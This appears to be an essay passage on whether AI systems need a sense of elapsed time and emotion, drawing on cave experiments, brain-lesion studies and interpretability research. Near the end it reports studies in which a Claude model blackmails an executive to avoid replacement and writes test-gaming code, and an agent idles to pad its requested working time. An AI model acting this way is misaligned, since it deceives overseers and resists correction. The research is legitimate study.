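Healthy people also track elapsed time badly without help. In 1962 the French geologist Michel Siffre lived alone in a cave with no watch, calendar or daylight. In the interview *Caveman* (Foer and Siffre, 2008), he recalls going down on 16 July and planning to leave on 14 September. When his team told him that the day had come, he thought it was 20 August, so 60 days had felt to him like 35. He also regularly tried to count to 120 at one number per second, and it took him five minutes.

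His body kept time much more accurately. Siffre slept and woke on a cycle of about 24 and a half hours, so some internal clock was working well, but he couldn't use it to work out the date. During a longer stay in Texas in 1972, some of his sleep cycles lasted about 48 hours, and he couldn't tell them apart from ordinary days.

Siffre suspects that memory was to blame. In constant darkness nothing distinguished one day from another, he soon forgot what he had done two days before, and the whole stay became "like one long day". BBC Science Focus' *Volunteers spent 40 days in a cave with no natural light* describes the Deep Time experiment, in which a team lived underground for 40 days without clocks. They also underestimated their stay, which felt more like 29 days (WBUR, 2021). People may judge very short periods by something other than memory, since H.M. could reproduce intervals of up to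 20 seconds normally but badly underestimated longer ones.

Nobody would say that Siffre became less intelligent in the cave, where he read, wrote, carried out research and thought about his future. His plan to leave on a particular date worked because other people had a calendar and a telephone. So even people depend heavily on daylight, routine and clocks to keep track of days, and a machine that needs a clock is not very different in this respect.

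### What a transformer registers

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, gets information about order from positional encodings, which mark each token's place in the sequence. The encodings don't show whether a second or a month passed between token 499 and token 500. Suppose a user asks for a share price, goes to lunch, and then asks "And now?" Unless the software adds the time, the model receives the same input as if the user had asked straight away.

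Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, suggest that a model could still infer some durations from the amount of text:

$$T_{\text{wall}} = T_{\text{tok}} \times V$$

Here $T_{\text{wall}}$ is the time in seconds, $T_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens and $V$ is the number of seconds per token. $V$ is fairly steady while the model is writing. At a hundredth of a second per token, for example, 500 tokens take 5 seconds. But $V$ can take almost any value while the user is thinking and typing, because a two-word message may follow a pause of two seconds or two hours. The model does no computing during that pause, so it cannot count the seconds.

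A model would need information about its speed to estimate how long even its own writing will take. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds to generate on one kind of chip, 20 on a cheaper one and 8 over the internet. The model may have no information about which of these applies.

The obvious remedy is for the software to write the time at the start of each message, which gives the model the information to work out how long the user was away. The model still has to take the timestamps into account, calculate the gap and determine whether it matters. After two hours, for example, it may need to update a share price but not the radius of the Earth.

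### Guessing how long a task takes

Garikaparthi gave four models 68 tasks, such as writing code, debugging and summarising, most of which took between 1 and 90 seconds. Before starting each task, the model estimated how many seconds it would need. In the median case, GPT-5's estimate was 6.1 times the real duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. GPT-5 tended to give longer estimates for longer tasks (the correlation was 0.55). Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, typically guessed too low, and their guesses had no clear relation to the real times.

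The overestimates make sense if GPT-5 and GPT-4o learned about durations from texts about people, who take minutes over things that a model does in seconds. But GPT-4o also underestimated durations on six longer jobs with tools, afterwards estimating 30 seconds for runs that had lasted 10 minutes.

Deciding which of two tasks takes longer should be easier, because it doesn't require knowing the speed of the hardware. Garikaparthi chose 26 pairs on which simple rules of thumb would fail. In 11 of these, the task that looked harder was quicker. For instance, programming a certain kind of cache counted as hard but took 9.4 seconds, while a logic puzzle of medium difficulty took 10.1. GPT-5 got only 2 of the 11 right, which suggests that it was judging by apparent difficulty. This is not very strong evidence, however. Random guessing would do as badly about 3% of the time, and the other three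 models scored close to half. If all four models were guessing, the chance that at least one would do as badly as GPT-5 is about one in eight.

Wang and colleagues are more positive about what models can do. They showed six open models 300 pairs of chatbot responses, told them that the same system had written both at a constant speed, and asked which had taken longer. The models were right between 67% and 92% of the time, and nearly always when they also saw the token counts. The researchers then added false timestamps that showed the longer response taking less time, and scored the models on whether they answered according to the timestamps. When the token counts were also included, the two smallest models did so in fewer than 17% of cases and the two reasoning models in more than 94%.

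This shows that models can connect length with duration, and that better ones treat a clock as more reliable than a rule of thumb. It doesn't show that they notice time passing, because a person could answer the same questions from a printout. The other two experiments by Wang and colleagues have a similar weakness. Models wrote slightly shorter answers when users said they were in a hurry, but "be quick" is also a way of asking for a short answer. In a game where every 500 tokens of reasoning took 5 seconds off a bomb's countdown, two of the four models clearly wrote less as time ran out. But they were reading a clock, because the game displayed the remaining seconds at every move.

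### Acting as if no time had passed

In practice, it matters more whether a model acts differently once time has passed. Cheng and colleagues tested this with conversations in which an agent had already looked something up or carried out a request. The user then asked a follow-up question, and the agent could rely on the earlier result or check again with a tool. The 76 scenarios ranged from published regulations, which rarely change, to share prices, which change constantly. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged what the agent should do in each case, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which the judges clearly agreed.

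The score averages how often the agent checked when it should have and how often it didn't check when there was no need. An agent that always checks gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored a little over 55%, which is unsurprising because the three versions of a conversation looked identical. With timestamps, none reached 65%.

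The second result is more worrying because the models had the information they needed. Most responded to timestamps by checking more often in both kinds of case, as if the times were a general warning. Giving them the length of the gap, so that they didn't have to subtract, hardly helped, and neither did a brief reminder to be aware of elapsed time. The Qwen3 models' reasoning included a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

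Detailed examples did help some of the stronger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, and a single round of training on part of the data greatly improved small open models. So the failure seems to be largely a correctable result of how models are trained. Ordinary chatbot training does little to make a model respond differently when the user has been away for a month rather than a minute. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier.

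### Working for as long as someone asks

In the most recent and most demanding test, *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) collected 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks and asked three agents to work on each for a set time, from a minute to 60 hours. Every agent could check a clock. The researchers also asked the agents to predict how long tasks would take and, for 23 finished tasks, to estimate how long they had taken. An error of 3 in the table means that estimates were typically off by a factor of three in either direction. (METR's "time horizon" measures how long a task takes skilled people, not whether a model is aware of time.)

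| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 63% | 39% | 4% |
| How many times longer the agent worked when asked for 16 times longer | 12.1 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| Typical error when predicting | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Typical error afterwards, with time cues removed | 2.6 | 5.4 | 2.6 |

Astra was far better than Fable at keeping to a requested time but slightly worse at predicting how long it would need, so these are evidently different skills. All three agents usually overestimated the time they would need, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

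Fable's 4% looks like a simple inability to keep time, and sometimes it was. In one run, the request was for 75 seconds, but Fable thought about the problem for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, so it in effect began timing ten minutes late. It wrote that it was checking the clock to pace itself against the "1.25-minute window", and it answered after 15 minutes.

Often, though, Fable stopped because it had finished. On open-ended work, where there was always more to improve, its working time followed the request much more closely. It also isn't obvious that anyone should want an agent to spend 20 minutes on a multiple-choice question. For nearly two thirds of the tasks, an agent scored the same when asked to work for the longest time as when asked to work for the shortest. In 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers could classify, Astra apparently finished and then ran a command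 that did nothing until the time was up. A user who asked for an hour's work would probably prefer Fable's early answer to one delayed by waiting, as long as Fable said it had stopped early.

When the agents estimated afterwards how long a session had taken, they worked it out from the record, much as someone might work out the length of a walk from the times on their photos. With the full record, Sol's typical error was only 7%. Once Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed timestamps and other clues, Sol's estimates were off by a factor of more than five. Most of Sol's and Astra's errors came from short exam questions. On the other tasks, estimates made without clues were typically off by a factor of 1.4 for Astra, 1.7 for Sol and 2.0 for Fable. Siffre's estimate in the cave was also off by a factor of about 1.7, though over two months.

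### Missing information, or failure to use it?

Some systems lack information about the time and others fail to use it, and these faults have different remedies. Without a time signal, no system, however intelligent, could tell whether a user had been away for a minute or a day. A clock supplies that information, but the agents that Cheng and colleagues tested often ignored it, and Fable had the same access to a clock as Astra.

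Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, come closest to separating the two. They trained a small language model to choose actions that depended partly on elapsed time, such as whether to reuse stored data or fetch it again. The prompt described the situation but not the time. Instead, the elapsed seconds $\tau$ went straight into the network's internal calculations as a list of 31 numbers:

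$$\chi(\tau) = \left[\sin\tfrac{\tau}{T_1}, \cos\tfrac{\tau}{T_1}, \ldots, \sin\tfrac{\tau}{T_{15}}, \cos\tfrac{\tau}{T_{15}}, \log(1+\tau)\right]$$

Each sine and cosine pair works like the hand of a clock. The fastest hand goes round in about 13 seconds and the slowest in about 44 days, while the last number keeps growing. The model chose correctly 93% of the time with this signal, 55% without it, and 33% when times were shuffled between examples, so it was using the signal.

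Siavoshian and colleagues got even higher accuracy, 99%, when they used a much simpler method, writing the time into the prompt and training the model to use it. A special channel for time may have other advantages, such as being harder for a malicious user to tamper with, but these results don't suggest that a model needs one to handle time well. The training generalized less well. The version with the internal signal got only 51% right on a type of problem it had not trained on, which involved waiting for a quota to reset.

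These experiments suggest that software can easily supply the missing information, and that models can learn to use it if developers train them to. The gap between Astra and Fable is consistent with this, because it remained when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the software around the two models. They suspect that rewarding models during training for keeping to a requested time could teach the skill, but they didn't test this. A commenter on *Large language models live in time* has also seen claims that developers deliberately train some recent models to understand durations, but this is hearsay. It is unclear whether a model can learn a general habit of checking how long ago something happened, or only the right response to situations like those in its training.

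The ability to track elapsed time looks like an enabling requirement for general intelligence, but one that is unusually easy to substitute for. Some definitions of intelligence leave it out. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the agent and its environment take turns, and the environment waits however long the agent takes to act. An agent that needed a century for each move would get the same score as one that made the same moves in a second each. That simplification is reasonable for mathematics or untimed chess, but not for cooking or looking after a patient. A system that ignores elapsed time will be bad at such work even if it reasons very well about everything else.

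If general intelligence requires the full range of human abilities, a system with no sense of elapsed time falls short. The cases of K.C. and Siffre suggest that it would be odd to treat this gap as very important. K.C. couldn't remember events from his past or imagine his future, and Siffre lost a reliable feel for the length of a day, yet both could still reason about time when asked. None of these experiments was designed to test the separate question of whether a model has anything like Husserl's flowing present.

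## Does good human judgement depend on emotion?

Losing emotion may do more harm than losing part of one's sense of time. The usual evidence is a patient whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio calls Elliot. Elliot was a responsible man with a good career until the age of 35, when an operation for a brain tumour damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. Eslinger and Damasio first described him in 1985, under the initials EVR. According to *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017), he became too unreliable and disorganised to keep a job, went bankrupt in an ill-advised business, divorced, had a short relationship with a disreputable partner and finally moved in with his parents. *Economic and social values in the brain* reports that he could spend hours on a decision as small as choosing a restaurant,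 going through the seating plan and menu of each one.

Yet he did well on almost every test his doctors tried. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) reports that his general intellect and memory were intact. He got a perfect score on a card-sorting test much like the one on which GPT-5 scored zero. When researchers described social problems and ethical dilemmas to him, his solutions were about as good as other people's, but he didn't act that sensibly in his own life.

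### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio noticed that patients like Elliot also showed and felt little emotion in situations that most people find emotional. He tested this by measuring skin conductance, which rises when people sweat even slightly. The patients responded normally to a loud noise but did not respond to pictures of mutilated bodies or social disasters. Healthy people and people with damage elsewhere in the brain did respond to the pictures.

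In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio (1996) proposes that the loss of emotion helps to explain the bad decisions. "Somatic" means "of the body". The hypothesis works roughly like this:

1. Someone lends money to a charming acquaintance and never sees it again. Their stomach sinks, and the ventromedial cortex stores a link between this kind of situation and that bodily state.
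2. Years later, another charming acquaintance suggests going into business together. The stored link revives some of the earlier bodily state.
3. The revived state marks the plan as bad, perhaps before the person has worked out what is wrong with it.
4. The person rejects the plan, or at least distrusts it, and thinks carefully about the options that are left.

The person may experience the marker as a gut feeling or not notice it. The body doesn't have to react. Damasio thinks the brain often uses an "as if body loop", in which the areas that normally register the body's state produce by themselves the pattern that a bodily reaction would cause.

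Without markers, all the options look about equally good, so the person has to reason through every one. Suppose someone compares 12 restaurants on five points each, which takes 60 judgements. If memories of bad meals rule out nine of the restaurants, only 15 judgements remain. Damasio thinks that patients like Elliot still remember the facts about their options but can no longer revive the bodily states that went with them. Their decisions are therefore slow, and they may ignore what experience should have taught them.

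### A game with four decks

Bechara and colleagues devised the Iowa Gambling Task as a laboratory test that Elliot would fail. A player gets $2,000 in play money and takes cards one at a time from four decks, without knowing that the game ends after 100 cards. Every card wins money, but some also bring a penalty.

| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
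| A | $100 | five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Ten cards from a bad deck produce a net result of $10 \times 100 - 1250 = -250$ dollars, a loss of $25 per card. Ten cards from a good deck produce $10 \times 50 - 250 = 250$ dollars, a gain of $25 per card. A player who took only cards from the bad decks would lose $2,500 over the whole game, which is more than the loan.

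Bechara and colleagues compared 44 healthy people, nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain and six patients with damage like Elliot's. The healthy players tried every deck, liked A and B at first, and gradually moved to C and D. The people with other brain damage played just as well. Elliot and the patients like him took more cards from the bad decks than from the good ones. After a big loss, Elliot would avoid that deck for a while, then go back to it. He played again after a month, again the next day and again six months later, and never improved.

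In another version of the game, where the penalty came first and the reward later, the immediate penalties influenced the patients more than the delayed rewards. Greed or indifference to losses therefore couldn't fully explain their choices. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients had a kind of "myopia" for the future. Missing somatic markers could explain this, but the researchers also considered whether the patients could imagine the consequences but couldn't keep them in mind long enough to act on them.

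Skin conductance measurements seemed to support the marker hypothesis. The same laboratory took them from seven patients and 12 healthy people during the game for *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996). According to Damasio, healthy players began to show strong responses in the few seconds before they took a card from a bad deck. The patients never did, although they responded normally after losing money. *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) added that healthy players showed these responses and began to make good choices before they knew which strategy was best. Some patients worked out which decks were risky but still chose badly, rather as Elliot did in life.

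### Did the players know more than they said?

The 1997 result suggests that bodily signals guided healthy players before conscious knowledge could. But that interpretation depends on how well the experimenters measured what players knew. They stopped the game every so often to make open-ended requests, such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game." People often leave things out when they answer such requests, especially things they aren't sure of.

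Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, asked 20 students much more specific questions after the first 20 cards and then after every ten. The students rated each deck, estimated its wins and losses, and named the deck they would pick if they had to stick with one. Every time, most could identify one of the two decks that had paid best so far. Their answers were more reliable than their choices of cards, and nearly all the students who chose well could give figures that justified the choice. When Maia and McClelland put the original questions to another 20 students, they reproduced the statistically significant parts of the 1997 result, so the specific questions had probably revealed knowledge that the vague ones missed.

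This doesn't prove that the students acted on what they knew. Maia and McClelland accept that unconscious signals may also have influenced the students, but argue that such signals aren't needed to explain how the students played.

The skin responses are also ambiguous, because decks A and B have bigger swings as well as worse results. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment in which another group rearranged the game so that the good decks had the bigger swings. Players then showed stronger responses before taking cards from the good decks, though they still preferred those decks. Damasio's team replied that these responses could be positive markers. That is possible, but if the same response can mean "good" or "bad", the player needs other information to know which it means.

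Maia and McClelland make another objection that I find hard to answer on behalf of the original interpretation.

Each card's win and penalty arrive together, so players never have to choose between present and future gains. Even a player who cared only about the next card would do $50 better on average by choosing C or D. Short-sightedness alone therefore can't explain why the patients lose.

Their own explanation is based on the order of the cards. Someone who draws eight cards from deck B is $800 ahead, because the first penalty hasn't come yet. The patients may learn that the deck is good and then struggle to change their behaviour when it turns bad. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reshuffled the decks to remove this early advantage, patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people. Elliot's perfect card-sorting score counts slightly against this explanation,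 since that test also requires people to abandon a rule that has stopped working, although the rule hasn't been earning them money.

### Is the body needed?

People with pure autonomic failure offer a more direct test of the body's role. In this disease, the nerves that control automatic responses such as sweating stop working properly, usually from middle age. If good choices depended on feedback from those responses, patients should do badly on the gambling task. *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004) reports that they did as well as healthy people on that task, on recognising emotions in faces and on tests of social understanding. They did worse only on a test of attributing emotions.

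Damasio's hypothesis is compatible with this result. The patients had decades of normal bodily responses before they fell ill, and their brains may have kept producing "as if" versions of them. But the more the hypothesis relies on the "as if" loop, the less it has to do with the body, and the harder it is to refute by studying the body. A stored evaluation that the brain can revive without any bodily change also seems much more like something a machine could have than a bodily response does.

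Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2005) reviewed the debate in *The somatic marker hypothesis* and called the hypothesis elegant but in need of more evidence. They saw reasonable support for the brain circuit that Damasio proposed, but thought the gambling results could equally well come from problems with working memory, trouble reversing what one has learned, a taste for risk, or apathy.

### What else the damage affects

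Later studies have confirmed that patients with ventromedial damage do badly at the original game. Schneider and Koenigs cite one with 344 participants, in which poor play was most strongly associated with damage to this region. They regard the exact mechanism as unsettled, partly because the same damage impairs many other abilities. The patients come up with fewer workable solutions to everyday problems, such as finding a flat, and have trouble imagining future events. Their preferences are also less consistent, so they may prefer X to Y and Y to Z but choose Z over X. Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron bar through his frontal lobes in 1848, reportedly wouldn't take $1,000 for a few pebbles he had picked up from a river bed. Any of these problems could ruin a business, regardless of the owner's emotions.

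*The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking* compared 12 patients with 41 healthy people, who chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. The patients discounted later rewards more steeply. But when they imagined a personal event at the time the reward was due, they became more willing to wait, as the healthy people did. By contrast, K.C. couldn't picture his own future but valued later rewards normally.

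It isn't clear how much emotion these patients lack. According to Schneider and Koenigs, some studies found that they felt less regret and less negative emotion, while others found normal regret, normal responses to attempts to change their mood, and more negative emotion in general. Many patients are irritable, so they don't lack emotion entirely. Bechara and Damasio have suggested that the region matters for emotion about what might happen but not about what has just happened. This would fit the skin responses, which were missing before a bad choice and normal after a loss.

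Damage to this region does not always make decisions worse. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* reports that 17 people with damage in or near it were less biased than 33 healthy people. Only one of the 17 had damage on both sides, as Elliot did, so the others may have kept most of what he lost. Still, if emotion causes some of these biases, it sometimes distorts judgement.

### Emotion as an interruption

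Some theories start from what emotion does in a mind and leave open how it feels. The best known is by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and cognitive psychology. Simon wrote *Motivational and emotional controls of cognition* (1967) in response to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had complained that computer programs didn't grow through experience, had no emotions and pursued only one motive at a time. Simon left the first complaint, an early version of the worry about continual learning, for another paper.

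Simon argues that a mind that can attend to only a few things at once can still serve many goals by dealing with them in turn. It works on one until it succeeds, gets a good enough result, or runs out of time or ideas. None of this needs emotion. But taking goals in turn doesn't work when something urgent happens. A person who smells smoke while filling in a tax return should leave the form and deal with the smoke.

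Simon concludes that such a mind must also keep checking for urgent needs while it works on something else, and that whatever does the checking must be able to stop the current activity. The trigger can be an outside event such as a loud noise, a bodily need such as hunger, or a memory that causes anxiety. Simon identifies this interrupt system with much of what people call emotion. This explains why emotion often fades with practice. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, whereas an experienced cyclist has learned to do both. It also explains why other people arouse so much emotion, since they are the least predictable part of most people's surroundings.

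The body plays a smaller part in Simon's theory than in Damasio's hypothesis. Simon thought the evidence showed that the interruption causes a racing heart, not the other way round, and he largely set feelings aside. He also said that his subject was human behaviour, not what computers could do, and he doubted that his theory covered emotions like those people feel when listening to music.

Emotion seems to be more than a simple interrupt system. A phone stops playing music when someone calls, but nobody thinks it feels alarm. A frightened person may keep noticing possible dangers for hours and struggle to concentrate on anything else.

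Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, come closer to explaining this. They describe emotions as resulting from interactions among a mind's motives, beliefs and perceptions. An event that fulfils or violates one motive, or seems about to, can disturb the processes that other motives have started. For example, a delivery robot might have to arrive by noon, keep its battery charged and avoid hurting anyone. One day a child runs out from behind a parked van, and the robot just manages to stop. If it then keeps generating new goals to check behind every van, and these keep disrupting its plan to arrive by noon, it is in a state rather like anxiety, even though it has no anxiety module. Sloman and Croucher expect states like this in any robot that has many motives and limited powers and has to cope with a changing world. Sloman (1990) agreed, in an online discussion, that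 emotions may emerge from the behaviour a system needs to survive in the real world.

If they are right, the need for emotion depends on a system's situation. A program working on one proof with no deadline has nothing to interrupt it, but a robot in traffic does, as does an agent running a shop while customers complain and stock runs out. Even then, the argument shows only that the system needs some way to shift its priorities quickly, not that it must feel anything or shift its priorities as humans do.

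### From Elliot to other kinds of mind

The studies of patients show that people can reason well on tests and still run their lives badly, and that damage to one part of the brain can be enough to cause this. They make it likely that healthy people rely on quick evaluations of their options, and that many of these evaluations come from emotion. The evidence that they must come from the body is much weaker.

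None of this evidence can show what every intelligence needs. Elliot's brain had relied on emotion for 35 years when he lost part of that system, and nothing else took over its work. Experiments on injured people can't rule out that an intelligence built differently could use a substitute for emotion.

For the gambling task, one is easy to find. A program could keep an average for each deck and update it after every card:

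$$m_n = m_{n-1} + \frac{x_n - m_{n-1}}{n}$$

Here $x_n$ is the money gained or lost on the $n$th card from that deck and $m_n$ is the new average. If nine cards from deck B win $100 each and the tenth brings a net loss of $1,150, the average falls from $100 to −$25. A program that tried every deck and then followed the highest average would soon settle on C or D. People can't easily do this in their heads. When Bechara and colleagues asked healthy players with excellent memories to keep track of the penalties, the players couldn't calculate the net result for any deck.

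Whether the program lacks emotion depends on how emotion is defined. Its averages serve one function of somatic markers, which is to let past outcomes guide the next choice. They are also a very simple value function, a kind of learned estimate. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has compared human emotions to value functions. Someone who defines emotion by its function could say that the program has a small part of it. But if emotion requires a body or a feeling, the program shows that the game can be won without emotion.

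Life is harder than the game because choices don't come sorted into decks. To learn from the lost loan, the person in Damasio's story must first recognise that the new business proposal is the same kind of situation. Damasio assumes people can do this. A machine would also have to do it well, with or without emotion, and then act on the result. Elliot gave sensible answers to other people's dilemmas but handled his own badly, so a model's good advice is weak evidence that it would choose well as an agent.

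## What plays the part of emotion in current systems?

Ilya Sutskever thinks a case like Elliot's may show something AI agents are missing. In Patel's November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, he recalls reading about a man who stopped feeling any emotion after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions, which evolution built in, adjust people's sense of how well they are doing. The closest thing to this in machine learning is a value function.

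He also thinks emotions are useful partly because they are simple. They evolved mostly in earlier mammals, yet they still guide people fairly well in a very different world. They are sometimes wrong, though. Hunger, if it counts as an emotion, is a poor guide when food is everywhere.

The patient's case is weaker evidence than this account suggests. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* points out that the injury may have damaged the man's thinking as well as his emotions. Elliot's case has the same problem. But whatever was wrong with the patient, an agent could benefit from a running estimate of how well it is doing.

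### Learning before the end of a task

A value function estimates how much future reward to expect from a given situation. An agent can learn from it by comparing what it expected with what it finds one step later. Researchers call the difference the prediction error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

- $s$ is the situation before the step, and $s'$ is the situation after it.
- $V(s)$ and $V(s')$ are the estimates of future reward from those two situations.
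- $r$ is any reward that arrives during the step.
- $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.
- $\delta$ is the prediction error, which is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse.

Suppose an agent has to write a program and gets a reward of 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. Delay doesn't reduce the reward, so $\gamma$ is 1. The agent has chosen a code library to build on and estimates its chance of success at 0.6.

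| What happens | $V(s)$ | $r$ | $V(s')$ | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The library turns out to lack an important feature | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| The agent finds a better library | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | +0.5 |
| The program works, and the task ends | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | +0.3 |

The first error occurs as soon as the plan goes wrong. If the agent corrects its estimates by half of each error, its estimate of the value of choosing the first library falls from 0.6 to 0.4, making it less likely to choose that library next time.

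If the agent received only a single score at the end, training would reinforce every step in this successful run, including the choice of the bad library. If the agent had stuck with that library, it might have worked for thousands of steps before getting a 0, and training would then have discouraged its sensible steps too. Over many runs these errors average out, because runs that begin with the bad library fail more often. That is why Sutskever says that anything a value function can do is also possible without one, "just more slowly".

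According to Sutskever, developers seem to have trained reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 using only the final score. In late 2025 he said that value functions did not play a very prominent role in the field, so he thought no machine-learning analogy for emotion was great. As one reason for their limited role, Patel mentioned that the Chinese company DeepSeek had found it hard to judge half-finished solutions, because a model often tries a wrong idea and then backs out of it. Sutskever thought deep learning could overcome this difficulty, and expected developers to use value functions "in the future, if not already".

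It is hard to say how far that had happened by late 2026, because the leading companies publish little about their training methods. Some open models were trained with PPO, an older method that normally trains a value function alongside the model. Developers also have language models grade other models' work, and Patel suggests that this is a sort of value function.

Even then, the model that people use need not contain the value function, because developers can put it in a separate network and discard that network after training. A training signal is therefore not evidence that the finished model has an emotion-like state.

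### Do models estimate how well they are doing?

A model could still have learned such an estimate for itself. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for one in small open models by training a probe, a small separate network, to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would get a problem right. The probe worked about as well using less than 1% of the neurons in a layer. Xu and colleagues then switched off the top 1% of these "value neurons" in one layer at a time. The model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75% to an average of 20%, but its recall of facts was about as good as before. Switching off random neurons hardly affected its accuracy on the mathematics problems.

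They also found what they call dopamine neurons, named after the brain cells that signal prediction errors. In their examples, one such neuron's activity peaked when the model found a crucial step in a problem and dropped when the model made a logical mistake.

Xu and colleagues describe the evidence from switching off neurons as preliminary. In one layer, switching off neurons chosen by a standard measure of importance, unrelated to reward, also lowered the model's score by 27 points. So some of the value neurons may matter only because they carry large signals that the rest of the network relies on. Even a perfect estimate of success would not be much like an emotion by itself, because it is possible to estimate the chances of success without caring about the result, as a bookmaker can with a horse race.

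*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) describes something closer to emotion. The researchers used rewards and punishments to train language models to move through a maze described in neutral terms. Then they isolated the internal pattern that went with punishment and added it while the models did unrelated tasks. This made words about failure and impossibility more likely and led the models to describe themselves more negatively. The pattern also lined up with negative emotion concepts. The researchers interpret it as part of an internal gauge of the system's success or failure in pursuing its goals.

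Sutskever was unsure whether pre-training on text could supply what the patient he described had lost. According to the summary of the maze study in Hollowell (2026), *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, the pattern was already partly present in models that had only been pre-trained. Reinforcement learning seems to have put this existing pattern to use. That suggests pre-training can supply at least part of what the patient lost, perhaps because so much human writing is about things going well or badly for someone.

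### The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed study of emotion in a language model is Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues' *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), which examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers, who work for Anthropic, started with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "brooding" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. Each story had to show a character feeling the emotion without naming it.

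The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. They calculated a vector for each emotion:

$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \bar{h}$$

Here $\bar{h}_e$ is the average activation over the 1,200 stories about emotion $e$, and $\bar{h}$ is the average across all the emotions. The vector $v_e$ is thus a direction that distinguishes emotion $e$ from the others. Finally, they removed the main patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral conversations.

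The vectors responded to situations as well as to emotional words. As the dose of Tylenol a user claimed to have taken became more dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active, although only the number in the message changed. The "surprised" vector jumped when a user asked about an attached contract but had attached nothing. In a long coding session, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do.

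To study the model's preferences, the researchers had it choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

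They then changed the activations directly, a technique called steering. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of that size raises the activity's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to about 77%. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered scores by 303 points.

Two further tests put the model under pressure. In one, it played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learned from emails that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In the other, the model had to write code that could add up lists of numbers in an impossibly short time. It could pass only by writing code that exploited a pattern in the test lists and would silently give wrong answers for some other lists. The table shows how often the model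 blackmailed or cheated. Each kind of steering changed the activations by 5% of their typical size.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. On the list task, the model's reasoning under steering towards "desperate" showed no obvious sign of emotion. Steering away from "calm" was easier to spot because it led to outbursts like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

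Other emotions had less predictable effects. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant. Reducing "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model then expressed fewer moral reservations. With strong steering towards "angry", the model told the whole company about the affair, so it lost its leverage. Human emotions can also prevent bad decisions in some situations and cause them in others.

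### Whose emotion is it?

The blackmail rates come from an early, unreleased version of Claude, and the released model rarely behaves this way, according to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). Sofroniew and colleagues say the final version is too aware of being in a test.

Steering also doesn't show how much a vector matters when researchers aren't pushing it up or down. To study that, the researchers ran six versions of the blackmail scenario 50 times each. The "desperate" vector tended to be more active, even before the model began its reply, in versions that led to more blackmail. This fits the steering results, but six versions is a small sample, and a more threatening scenario could increase both the vector's activity and the blackmail without one causing the other.

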